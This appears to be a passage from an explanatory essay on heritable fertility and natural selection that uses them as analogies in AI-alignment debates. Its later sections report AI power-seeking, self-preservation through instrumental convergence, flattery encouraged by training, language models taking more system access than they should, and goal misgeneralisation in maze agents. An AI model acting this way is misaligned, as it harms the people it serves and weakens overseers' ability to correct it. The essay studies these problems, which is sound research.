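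It is easier to measure the correlation between the number of children people have and the number their parents had. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes early research on the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers and daughters ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.1 in UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers.

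If genes were the only reason for the resemblance, heritability would be twice the correlation with one parent, because a child gets half its genes from each. A correlation of 0.1 would then mean a heritability of 0.2. But parents also pass on religion, class and ideas about family life, so doubling the correlation probably gives too high a figure. Heritability also changes with circumstances. Using this method for Iceland, Lynch found that it varied widely from decade to decade and tended to be higher when people had fewer children.

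### One generation of selection

Animal breeders use a simple formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*R* is the response, or the change in the average from one generation to the next, and *h*² is the heritability. *S* is the selection differential, which here is the gap between the average number of children among all adults and the average among parents, counting each parent once per child.

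The following population is invented. Both parents of a child have the same number of children, and all the children survive.

| Number of children | Share of adults | Share of the next generation they raise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 35% | 40% |
| 3 | 15% | 26% |
| 4 | 10% | 23% |

The adults average 1.75 children, but the typical child comes from a larger family, because larger families contribute more children and childless adults contribute none. If each parent is counted once per child, the average is 2.6 children, so *S* is 2.6 − 1.75 = 0.85. With a heritability of 0.2, the response is 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17, and the next generation averages 1.92 children. With a heritability of 0.05, it averages only 1.79.

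This is fast by evolutionary standards, but other influences on births can easily hide it. Taiwan's fertility rate fell by 0.19 between 2024 and 2025, which would cancel a generation of selection in the example.

### Will births recover by 2100?

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds heritable fertility to the United Nations' population forecasts. The UN had assumed that fertility in countries past the demographic transition would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page let it rise as children from large families became a larger share of the population. According to Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, they assumed a heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years. In their forecast, world fertility starts rising around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without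 heritability.

This projection is based mainly on the breeder's equation, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition*, which considers the result plausible but dependent on strong assumptions. One is that the other causes of falling births will soon stop operating, but there is little sign of this so far. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found no country whose own fertility trend was levelling off, and many countries have had low birth rates for decades without the steady recovery that the projection implies.

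Heritability also does not guarantee that births will return to replacement level. Suppose that a population contains only two kinds of couple, who average 1.2 and 1.9 children, and that all children take after their parents. The second kind will eventually make up nearly the whole population. Average fertility will rise to nearly 1.9, but the population will still shrink because that is below replacement.

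### Can new ways of life keep births low?

Children do not always follow their parents in family size. Colleran describes a model by Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) in which people inherit a preference about family size but can also adopt a small-family way of life they see around them. At the start, 80 per cent of people have a latent preference for few children. If children resemble their parents closely, births fall as the new way of life spreads but later recover, because the people it does not attract raise a growing share of each generation.

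In the model, fertility stays low only if new ways of life keep appearing and drawing people away from their parents' habits. For example, a long university education might attract some people from large families, and a career with frequent moves might later attract others.

A simpler, invented example shows how much depends on whether children keep their parents' way of life. In it, a tenth of couples follow a way of life that leads to three children, and the rest follow one that leads to an average of 1.5. The table shows the share of people who follow the large-family way of life.

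| Generation | If all children follow their parents | If half the children from large families switch |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| First | 18% | 9% |
| Second | 31% | 8% |
| Third | 47% | 8% |

If all children from large families follow their parents' example, this group makes up almost half of the population within three generations. If only half of them do, the group grows more slowly than the rest of the population, even though its parents have twice as many children as other parents.

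The Amish are a good real-world test because every member has to decide as an adult whether to join the church. Amish couples have around six children, and roughly 85 per cent of young people stay. Each generation should therefore be about 6 × 0.85 ÷ 2 = 2.55 times as large as the one before, so the population should double about every 20 years. The Amish have grown at about this rate, from around 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000 today. With six children per couple, growth would stop only if two thirds of the young left.

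Large families can therefore spread quickly where few people leave. But only about one in every 850 Americans is Amish, and a community that doubles every 20 years needs land and work for its children. If these run short, more of the young may leave or marry later. Amish growth is also weak evidence for genetic selection, since Amish customs and short schooling also favour large families. The growth might even mean that births recover among people who drop out of the competition for careers, which is different from wealth once again leading to more children.

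### Are genes linked to education becoming rarer?

Geneticists can look for selection more directly with polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. If people with higher scores have fewer children, the variants that raise the score will become rarer.

*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) compared genetic scores for education with the number of children that 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 had. A score one standard deviation higher went with 0.084 fewer children on average for women and 0.054 fewer for men.

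The effect on the next generation is smaller, because each parent passes on only half of their genes. Kong and colleagues therefore halved the difference and divided it by the average number of children:

Mothers: (−0.084 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.84 ≈ −0.015 standard deviations

Fathers: (−0.054 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.73 ≈ −0.010 standard deviations

People with high scores also had children later, which slows the spread of their genes a little further. Allowing for this, Kong and colleagues estimated that the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, or 0.03 per generation. A person with an average score in one generation would have been at about the 49th percentile in the generation before.

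A fall of 0.03 standard deviations in the score corresponds to a loss of about a week of schooling per generation. But the score explains less than 4 per cent of the differences in education between people, so it captures only a small part of the genetic influence. If the rest of that influence is under similar selection, the loss would be just under two months per generation. Jonathan Beauchamp's earlier study of about 20,000 Americans of European ancestry, born between 1931 and 1953, implied a loss of about a month and a half.

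Actual schooling has grown far more than this over the same period. Making the same assumption about the rest of the genetic influence, Kong and colleagues also calculated that selection would lower average IQ by 0.3 points per decade, but they cite an estimate that scores rose by 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978. Such a rapid rise must have come from changes in people's environment.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui tested 33 polygenic scores in UK Biobank, for traits ranging from education to body weight. People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education or better health generally had fewer children. The averages of several scores changed by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration and differences in who volunteered could also have contributed. When the researchers weighted the volunteers to resemble the wider population, the estimated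 effects of selection grew by an average of 48 per cent.

One explanation for this pattern is the earnings parents give up to care for children, which rise with pay. In a model based on this idea, the lost earnings matter most to people with low incomes and to single parents. Selection was indeed stronger among people with low incomes and those living without a partner.

Early births account for much of this selection. In Iceland, the link between a woman's score and her number of children disappeared when Kong and colleagues excluded children born before she was 22. In Britain, selection reversed among women who had their first child later. If very young parents become rarer, selection against these variants could weaken or stop.

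Selection has also changed direction before. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026) reports that genetic variants which now predict longer schooling became more common over thousands of years, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland. Most of these people lived in societies without writing, so selection cannot have favoured success at school. The variants overlap heavily with those that affect traits related to type 2 diabetes, and selection may have acted on something closer to those traits.

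### Why did Swedish men with higher test scores have more children?

Sweden once required nearly all young men to take an intelligence test before military service. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, linked the results to birth records and found that men with higher scores had more children. Their working paper, *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, covers 779,146 men. Those in the lowest of nine score groups averaged 1.41 children, while those in the groups above the middle averaged 1.87 to 1.89.

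The difference was larger within families. Compared with brothers who scored 100, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children and men in the highest group had 0.09 more. A poor or badly educated family is therefore unlikely to be the main reason men with low scores had few children.

Waiting until the men were at least 45 was important because men with low scores became fathers earlier, at an average age of 27.6 in the lowest group and 31 in the highest. Before age 30, they had about twice as many children as men with the highest scores, so a study that stopped at that age would have found the opposite result.

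In a later paper, *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility?* (2020), Kolk and Barclay found that income explained only part of the link. Marriage explained much more of it, which fits the finding that rich Swedish men have more children mainly because fewer of them are childless.

The Swedish and Icelandic results seem to contradict each other, but they use different measures. Across the whole Swedish sample, an intelligence test score one standard deviation higher went with about 0.07 more children. Among Icelandic men, a polygenic score for education one standard deviation higher went with about 0.05 fewer. Kong and colleagues suggest that the polygenic score may also reflect patience or a willingness to put off having children. Among the Icelandic men whose schooling they knew, each extra year of education went with slightly more children,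 while a higher polygenic score went with fewer.

The conscript study also left out women, among whom selection against these variants is stronger. Most of the Swedish difference is between men with low scores and everyone else. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points to rare variants that sharply reduce intelligence and also cause people, especially men, to have fewer children. Polygenic scores are built from common variants, so they can miss this effect.

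None of these results measures a person's worth. A variant can raise fitness in one society and lower it in another, and a score that explains 4 per cent of the differences in education predicts very little about any one person. Researchers have good reason to make these limits explicit, because much of the early work on intelligence and family size came from the eugenics movement, whose supporters wanted to control who had children. Abdellaoui and colleagues describe how such ideas led to forced sterilisation and genocide, and warn against using the new genetic findings in the same way.

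### How schooling came to matter for Estonian fathers

The link between success and family size can change much faster than genes do. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used population records for people born between 1925 and 1977. Over the whole period, more educated men had more children, while more educated women had fewer.

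| Education | Average children, men | Average children, women |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 1.64 | 2.14 |
| University or other tertiary | 1.98 | 1.74 |

Sons and daughters inherit the same genetic variants, so any that lead to longer schooling would increase the number of children men have and reduce the number women have. Much of the selection could therefore cancel out.

Education made little difference to family size among men born before about 1950, but it made more difference among those born later. Meitern and Hõrak think this was because education became more valuable to men looking for a partner after the Soviet system collapsed. In 1989, employees with a university education earned only 8 per cent more than the average wage. Education paid far better in the market economy that followed, and men with only primary schooling lost income and jobs.

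The records probably exaggerate the gap, because they identify a father only if the mother names him, and the missing fathers may more often have had little education. But the least educated men also have low fertility in the Nordic countries, where records rarely omit the father. Estonia's gap appeared within a few decades, far too quickly for genetic change to have caused it. Abdellaoui and colleagues likewise attribute the return of a positive link between status and fertility in several rich countries to family policies, more flexible jobs and fathers doing more at home.

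## Does the case show that power drives come from evolution and not from intelligence?

The case of wealth and children shows that people can want wealth and rank without having worked out that these once led to more descendants. It doesn't show that only evolution can produce a drive for power. Rewards during a lifetime can also create an appetite for resources, and anyone who can plan has a reason to gather them because they help with almost any aim.

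These distinctions matter in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that very capable AI systems would try to gain power over people. According to the anthropomorphism objection, these researchers are attributing to machines a drive that humans have because of evolution, not intelligence.

### Horns, elephants and shmoos

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made the objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so being intelligent doesn't determine which goal one pursues. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain dominance and have children, which is why we tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. But they argue that intelligence doesn't create a wish to dominate any more than horns do.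 In AI, they write, intelligence and survival are "decoupled", so a machine can be intelligent without any instinct to survive.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018). He argued that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because human brains are products of natural selection, which is competitive. A machine designed by engineers could instead think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. The introduction to Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him calling the usual fear of intelligent machines a projection of "parochial alpha-male psychology".

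Elephants provide some evidence for this view. According to Zador and LeCun, female Asian elephants cooperate closely and have no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence alone can't explain why the males fight. But female elephants still seek food and water. Wanting to outrank rivals is different from wanting resources, and an AI system might gather money or computing power without trying to outrank anyone.

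Many people who fear powerful AI agree that intelligence does not determine goals, but they disagree that a machine is unlikely to seek power if it did not evolve. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, optimists believe that evolved aliens might threaten us but our own creations would not.

That position assumes that natural selection will not act on AI. Human Progress makes a case similar to Zador and LeCun's, comparing AI systems to domesticated animals, but it warns against letting them evolve in uncontrolled competition. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) finds it strange that people who worry about AI pay so little attention to natural selection. For example, if companies kept copying the systems that made the most money and discarded the rest, systems that were good at gaining resources could become more common even if nobody intended it.

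### What small families add to the objection

Modern birth rates seem to support the anthropomorphism objection. If people wanted wealth only as a way to have more descendants, the rich would have very large families, or would stop working once extra money no longer led to more children. Most do neither, so their desire for wealth doesn't depend on a calculation about fitness. This makes the desire look inherited rather than reasoned out.

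But people can reason about aims other than fitness. Someone who wants a home would save for it in much the same way with or without an inherited desire for wealth.

Bayes' rule shows how little the evidence separates these explanations. It multiplies the odds between two explanations by how much better one predicts the evidence than the other:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | inherited desire) / P(evidence | useful money)

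Suppose we first consider the two explanations, an inherited desire and intelligence, equally likely. If the probability that people would seek wealth without having many children is 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under the second, the odds in favour of an inherited desire become 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. Its probability rises only from 50 to 53 per cent.

The overearning experiments are more informative, because the extra chocolates and jokes were useless. Thinking about how many jokes they wanted made people accumulate fewer, which somewhat supports Zador and LeCun. But there was an obvious limit to how many jokes anyone could use, and many aims outside the laboratory have no such limit.

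### What each explanation would require of a machine

Natural selection acted only on results. It favoured people whose desires happened to lead to more descendants, and some of those people wanted resources. AI training also works through results. A procedure called gradient descent (unrelated to the wealth–fertility gradient) repeatedly makes small changes to a modern AI system's vast number of adjustable values to improve its score on examples or tasks. Developers decide what gets a high score, but they do not write the system's motives by hand. If gathering resources often raised the score, training might leave the system with a lasting tendency to gather them.

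Animals can learn to want things that played no role in their evolution. Wolfe's chimpanzees worked for poker chips that they could exchange for food, so their learning still built on an evolved desire for food. Experiments on AI systems are needed to find out whether a system's score can serve as a similar basis for learned desires.

Training would discourage such an appetite if it lowered a system's scores. Suppose one system gathers resources only when it has a use for them, while another gathers them regardless. If gathering helps in all of 1,000 training tasks, both systems get the same scores, so training cannot favour either. Now suppose that in 100 of the tasks gathering is useless and the second system loses 10 points each time it does so. It averages 100 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1 point less than the first, so training would tend to weaken the appetite. Developers can add tasks like these,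 but our ancestors may rarely have faced anything similar, because extra food or allies were nearly always useful.

A machine might also seek resources without wanting them for their own sake. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Quillette quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying, "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." A robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid destruction even if it had no survival instinct.

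How strong the reason is depends on the aim. Let *p*₀ be the chance of success with the resources an agent already has and *p*₁ the chance after it gathers more. If success is worth *V* and gathering costs *C*, gathering makes sense when:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C*

Instrumental convergence does not imply that every intelligent agent wants unlimited resources. Modest aims give little reason to seek power. If *V* is the value of achieving the goal, a robot that already has a 99 per cent chance of fetching the coffee can gain at most 0.01*V* from more power. A system that tries to cure every disease might raise its chance from 1 to 50 per cent, a gain of 0.49*V*. A system that cares about staying within its instructions would also count breaking them as a large loss.

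| Explanation | What it requires of people | What it would require of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited appetite | Ancestors who wanted more resources or rank left more descendants | Selection among AI systems favours those that gain resources |
| Learned appetite | Rewards during life make resources attractive in themselves | Training often rewards gathering resources and rarely penalises it when it is useless |
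| Usefulness | People have aims that money helps them reach | Systems plan towards aims that more resources would help them reach, at an acceptable cost |

A machine that did not evolve could also pick up the human drive by imitation. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about people who want money and power.

The anthropomorphism objection works well against the argument that AI will want to dominate simply because intelligent humans often do. It is much weaker against the other explanations, since a machine could learn an appetite for power, or seek power because it is useful, without having evolved.

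### A selected mind that ignores its selector's criterion

Some researchers draw a broader lesson from human evolution, that a process can select a mind for one result and still produce a mind that wants something else. Nate Soares made the best-known version of this argument in 2022, and Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes it in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate. A "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for the point at which an AI system's abilities extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not.

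Soares argues that our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of fitness, since they had no concept of it. Modern people do have the concept, but learning about evolution did not make them adopt fitness as a goal. Byrnes remarks that if it had, people would offer their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

In the early essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined people who cared only about fitness. Unlike almost everyone, they would have sex only to reproduce, and they would eat because they had concluded that reproduction required food, not because they liked the taste.

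Understanding a goal is therefore different from adopting it. A biologist, for example, can explain fitness precisely and be content with two children. Pinker argues that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to interpret its instructions sensibly. That may be right, but the system would follow them only if doing so were one of its goals.

Byrnes also quotes Yudkowsky's explanation for why abilities might carry over to new conditions better than goals do. Failed predictions correct false beliefs, but they don't correct goals in the same way. A hunter who is wrong about where the antelope are comes home hungry, but a couple who stop at two children have not failed at anything they were trying to do. AI researchers call a similar problem goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only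 in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The economist Robin Hanson summarised it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) as the claim that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. For instance, it would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception.

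*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer designing a machine from first principles. If this is right, Pinker's contrast between designed and evolved minds does not fit modern AI well. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI system could acquire many shallow drives during training, somewhat like a squirrel's, and keep some of them as it became more capable.

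Resources could be useful to a system with almost any ambitious aim, even if it had no love of power. This argument doesn't assume that machines will share human ambitions, so the anthropomorphism objection does not refute it.

However, contraception is a poor illustration of when human goals diverged from reproductive success. Births in Europe fell long before the pill, so the important change was in how many children people wanted. The broader lesson also rests on a single example, which shows that a mind shaped by selection can end up with goals that do not match the selection criterion, but not how often this happens or whether AI training would have the same result.

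### Was fitness ever the target?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) objects that natural selection never had a target for humans to miss. Selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

Sotala illustrates this with someone who breeds moths to be pale. Suppose one gene affects their colour, and 60 per cent of its copies in a population of 100 moths are the light version. The breeder keeps all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one copy of each version, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation receives:

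Light copies: 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400

Dark copies: 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600

The population began with 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the light version's fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45 and the dark version's is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder's goal was pale moths, not high fitness.

The favoured trait can also change in the wild. Pale peppered moths were well camouflaged in England until factory pollution blackened their surroundings. Dark moths then became more common, and pale ones recovered when the pollution cleared.

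In Sotala's view, most people still want what selection favoured, including sex, children and the chance to look after them. They have also long adjusted family size to circumstances. Children are more of a burden to foragers than to farmers, who can use them as workers, and foragers have smaller families. People limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Rich modern people may have few children because they weigh the same things in new circumstances.

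Sotala draws a cautiously optimistic conclusion about AI. The traits that natural selection favours keep changing, but developers can keep selecting for the same thing, so a system should be more likely to go on doing what it was selected to do.

Sotala is right that natural selection has no goal. But developers care both whether a system keeps the traits that training favoured and whether those were the right traits. Training can favour the wrong traits even when its criterion stays constant. For example, if developers reward answers that users like, they may encourage flattery as well as accuracy.

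Sotala's account also gives little reassurance that AI systems won't seek power. If minds tend to keep wanting what selection favoured, a system rewarded in training for gathering resources should keep gathering them.

### Do eight billion people count as a success?

Another reply is that natural selection succeeded with humans. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, measures success by the number of copies of human genes. (Alignment here means a match between a system's aims and those of whatever created it.) Cannell calculates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had died out.

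The size of today's population is a poor measure of how well people's current desires lead to reproduction, because low birth rates are so recent. Rich English couples began having fewer births after 1780, only about ten generations ago. Most of the population growth happened while families were still big or while death rates were falling faster than birth rates.

Critics who commented on Cannell's post also objected that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, even if the population shrinks. If people with a certain gene always have 5 per cent more children than people without it, the gene will become universal. This is true even if the average number of children falls from 2.2 to 1.8 per couple as the gene spreads, so that the population goes from growing to shrinking. Selection therefore does not always increase the total number of genes.

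Cannell replied that such details do not matter, because humans have avoided extinction. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims that a mismatch between a mind and the process that created it must end in complete failure, but it sets a low standard. A couple who could raise ten children but raise two achieve only a fifth of their potential reproduction, however numerous their species is. Similarly, developers who wanted AI to benefit people would not be satisfied with just any benefit above zero.

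In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace suggests that natural selection, in its widest sense, favours whatever continues to exist, and that humans may do very well by that standard if they eventually settle other planets. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly argues that most people want a future with many people like themselves, which makes them at least partly aligned with spreading their genes.

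In the most useful reply to Grace, a commenter pointed out that survival helps with most goals. People would probably try to survive whatever else they wanted, so their survival doesn't show that they adopted evolution's selection criterion as a goal. Developers could expect similar luck only if they wanted something that would be useful to an AI system whatever its other goals. Keeping itself running may be useful in that way, but looking after people is less likely to be.

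### How AI training differs from natural selection

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the human case had causes specific to evolution. Natural selection changes genomes, and a genome influences behaviour only indirectly, by building a brain that then learns. AI training directly adjusts the parameters that produce a system's behaviour, and does so far more often than natural selection changes genomes. At 25 years per generation, humans have had only about 4,000 generations in the past 100,000 years.

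Pope also argues that our ancestors had no concept of fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it. Modern AI systems learn about human values during training, according to a summary of Pope's *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. This is an important advantage because developers can reward a system for acting on those values. It does not guarantee that the system will adopt them, just as people did not adopt fitness as a goal when they learned about it.

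*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* answers that a case can still be a useful analogy after we have explained what happened in it. That is true, but the more the human case depended on how natural selection works, the less we can learn from it about a process that works differently.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is not a close analogy for AI training. He prefers to compare training with how a person learns during life.

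| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that sets up and runs training |
| Learning during life | Training |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained system's behaviour |
| Evolution | An automated search for better settings for the code |

Byrnes then tells a story in which a demigod called Ev, living 100,000 years ago, designed humans to have high fitness. She gave them the ability to learn, along with drives such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tested her design in Africa, where it worked well, then left people alone until 2025. When she returned, she found ice cream, video games and people who took medicines to suppress the hunger she had given them.

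In the story, Ev chose people's rewards deliberately, and their behaviour still surprised her. This answers part of Pope's argument and weakens the contrast between evolved and designed minds. Byrnes thinks some AI developers could make similar mistakes, and argues that certain drives LeCun has proposed for future AI would themselves lead to power-seeking.

But real developers have tools that Ev did not use. They can test a system in isolation, examine its internal workings, try to make it accept correction, and supervise it while it works. Byrnes doubts that tests before release can give much confidence in a system that later learns new things and invents new options. He thinks continuing supervision matters more, since Ev was absent for 100,000 years.

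Supervision is the biggest difference between AI training and the case of small families. Nobody was watching for the moment when wealth stopped leading to many more children, and natural selection has been too slow to correct the mismatch. Developers can retrain an AI system within weeks, but only if they notice a problem. In the invented example of the 1,000 tasks, a system that seeks resources for their own sake looks the same as one that merely plans well until both face a task in which extra resources are useless.

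Beren Millidge, whose argument Byrnes also reviews, is more hopeful because knowing what we want is often easier than knowing how to achieve it. Most people would oppose creating a super-plague, though they have no idea how to make one. If an AI system learned such preferences firmly, they could guide it in situations far beyond its training. Byrnes worries that the system might hold them only in a form that stops working as its ideas and options change.

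### When the rich have more children but still stop at two

Where wealthier people tend to have more children, as among Swedish men, the desire for wealth may still serve its evolutionary function by raising fitness a little.

The gradient does not show that people are pursuing fitness, because it describes the results of their behaviour, not their reasons for it. The fertility shortfall is better evidence about what people want, because even rich couples stop far below the number of children they could raise, even though larger families in Uppsala left more descendants.

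Soares's broader claim therefore holds in a moderate form. Human behaviour still partly meets the criterion that selected it. People have children, and those with more money sometimes have more of them, but they use little of their wealth for this purpose. An AI system could likewise do some of what its developers wanted while using most of its abilities for something else. Developers might find this harder to spot than complete failure, just as a positive relationship between wealth and number of children can make it harder to see that people have fewer children than they could afford.

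Sotala's objection also partly holds, because people still want partners, children and respect. But families shrank even though those desires remained. This is a bigger problem for Cannell's argument, since a species can be numerous while its members leave far fewer descendants than they could. It does not affect Pope's and Byrnes's points about training, which do not depend on how many children people have.

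The anthropomorphism objection does not depend on the direction of the wealth-fertility gradient either. It requires that people want wealth for reasons other than fitness, and they do. But the human evidence includes no case of intelligence without the other possible sources of the drive. Every adult has an evolutionary past, years of experience in which resources led to rewards, and plans that money would help with. We can't remove one of these from a person to see whether they stop seeking wealth.

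## Do trained AI systems come to pursue means as ends?

Some small AI systems have kept pursuing a means after it stopped being useful. In the clearest case, a program that earned rewards only for opening chests went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Large language models show much fainter signs of this. When they take more access to a computer system than they should, they mostly seem to be trying to finish a task or to have misunderstood it. Researchers have not yet shown that any of these models values access for its own sake.

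### The program that collected too many keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks to play simple video games. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In one game, the program moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

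The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent (the trained program) in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The game displays pictures of the keys the agent holds in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach them while chests remained unopened.

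The agent could still find its way around, so this was goal misgeneralisation, not a loss of skill. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour but don't count the surplus keys. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a similar game with fixed numbers of keys and chests. Their usual training maze had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test maze had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either. Agents that had rarely or never trained with plentiful keys did badly in the test mazes, and the worst performers tended to carry the most keys.

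### Why training did not correct the mistake

In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key can open a chest, so an agent that tries to collect keys behaves much like one that tries to open chests and earns similar rewards. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may also have been the easier goal to learn, because agents succeed at it more often.

Even when keys are plentiful, an agent that collects too many may reduce its reward only slightly. In both versions of the game, a reward loses 0.1 per cent of its value with each step the agent takes to reach it. If a detour for useless keys delays every chest by 60 steps, the agent keeps 0.999^60, or about 94 per cent, of its reward, provided it doesn't run out of time. If only one training maze in a hundred has spare keys, this 6 per cent loss lowers the average reward by about 0.06 per cent.

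Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour in only a share *α* of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most *α* on average. If training accepts any agent within *ε* of the best possible score, the wrong goal can survive whenever:

*α* ≤ *ε*

If training accepts a score 2 per cent below the best, an agent can fail completely in 1 per cent of levels and still pass. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training that does not distinguish between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new conditions.

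Chance can affect which goal an agent learns. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes more than 1,000 agents trained in a simple maze game. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, sometimes preferred different objects.

### How much variety does training need?

Training can prevent these mistakes if it includes enough situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. In the game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right, and they generally ignored the coin when Langosco and colleagues moved it. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was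 also enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that some games need more variety than others. The table shows roughly how common these revealing levels had to be before ordinary training worked well.

| Game | Intended goal | What agents pursued instead | Revealing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | The dish | 1% |
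| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | The corner | 10% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Keys | 10% |

They also tested a method that trains the agent more often on mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, an agent that collects too many keys will then keep meeting mazes where doing so reduces its reward. The most advanced version worked even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing, but it needed to know the best possible score for each maze. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. Agents rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better they could do.

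### How close is the comparison with wealth?

| | The maze agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| What the process favoured | Opening chests | Leaving descendants |
| What helped | Keys | Wealth and rank |
| Earlier conditions | Every key could open a chest | Richer men usually raised more children |
| New conditions | Some keys are useless | Extra wealth leads to few extra children |
| What continues | Collecting keys | Seeking wealth |

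The main difference is that the agent ran out of chests, whereas rich couples could still use their money to raise more children. The agent most resembled these couples when it chased the pictures of its own keys and left chests unopened.

Spare keys also have no other use, while money helps people reach many aims besides having children. In this respect, the agent was more like the people who earned chocolates they couldn't eat. But those people knew the limit in advance. The agent had trained only in mazes with more chests than keys, so it had little chance to learn that a key could be useless. It may have been following a rule that used to work, without anything like a desire for keys.

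Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why we should be careful about attributing a single goal to such an agent. One part of the CoinRun network chose actions, and another estimated how promising each position was. The second part rated positions beside the wall at the end of the level highest. But when the researchers made it possible to pass through the wall, the first part kept moving the agent right and took it through the wall all 114 times.

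Keys and chests is an early result from small networks in toy mazes. It shows that training can produce a system that keeps pursuing a means even when that means is useless, but it does not show how often this happens in larger systems.

### Useless keys and language models

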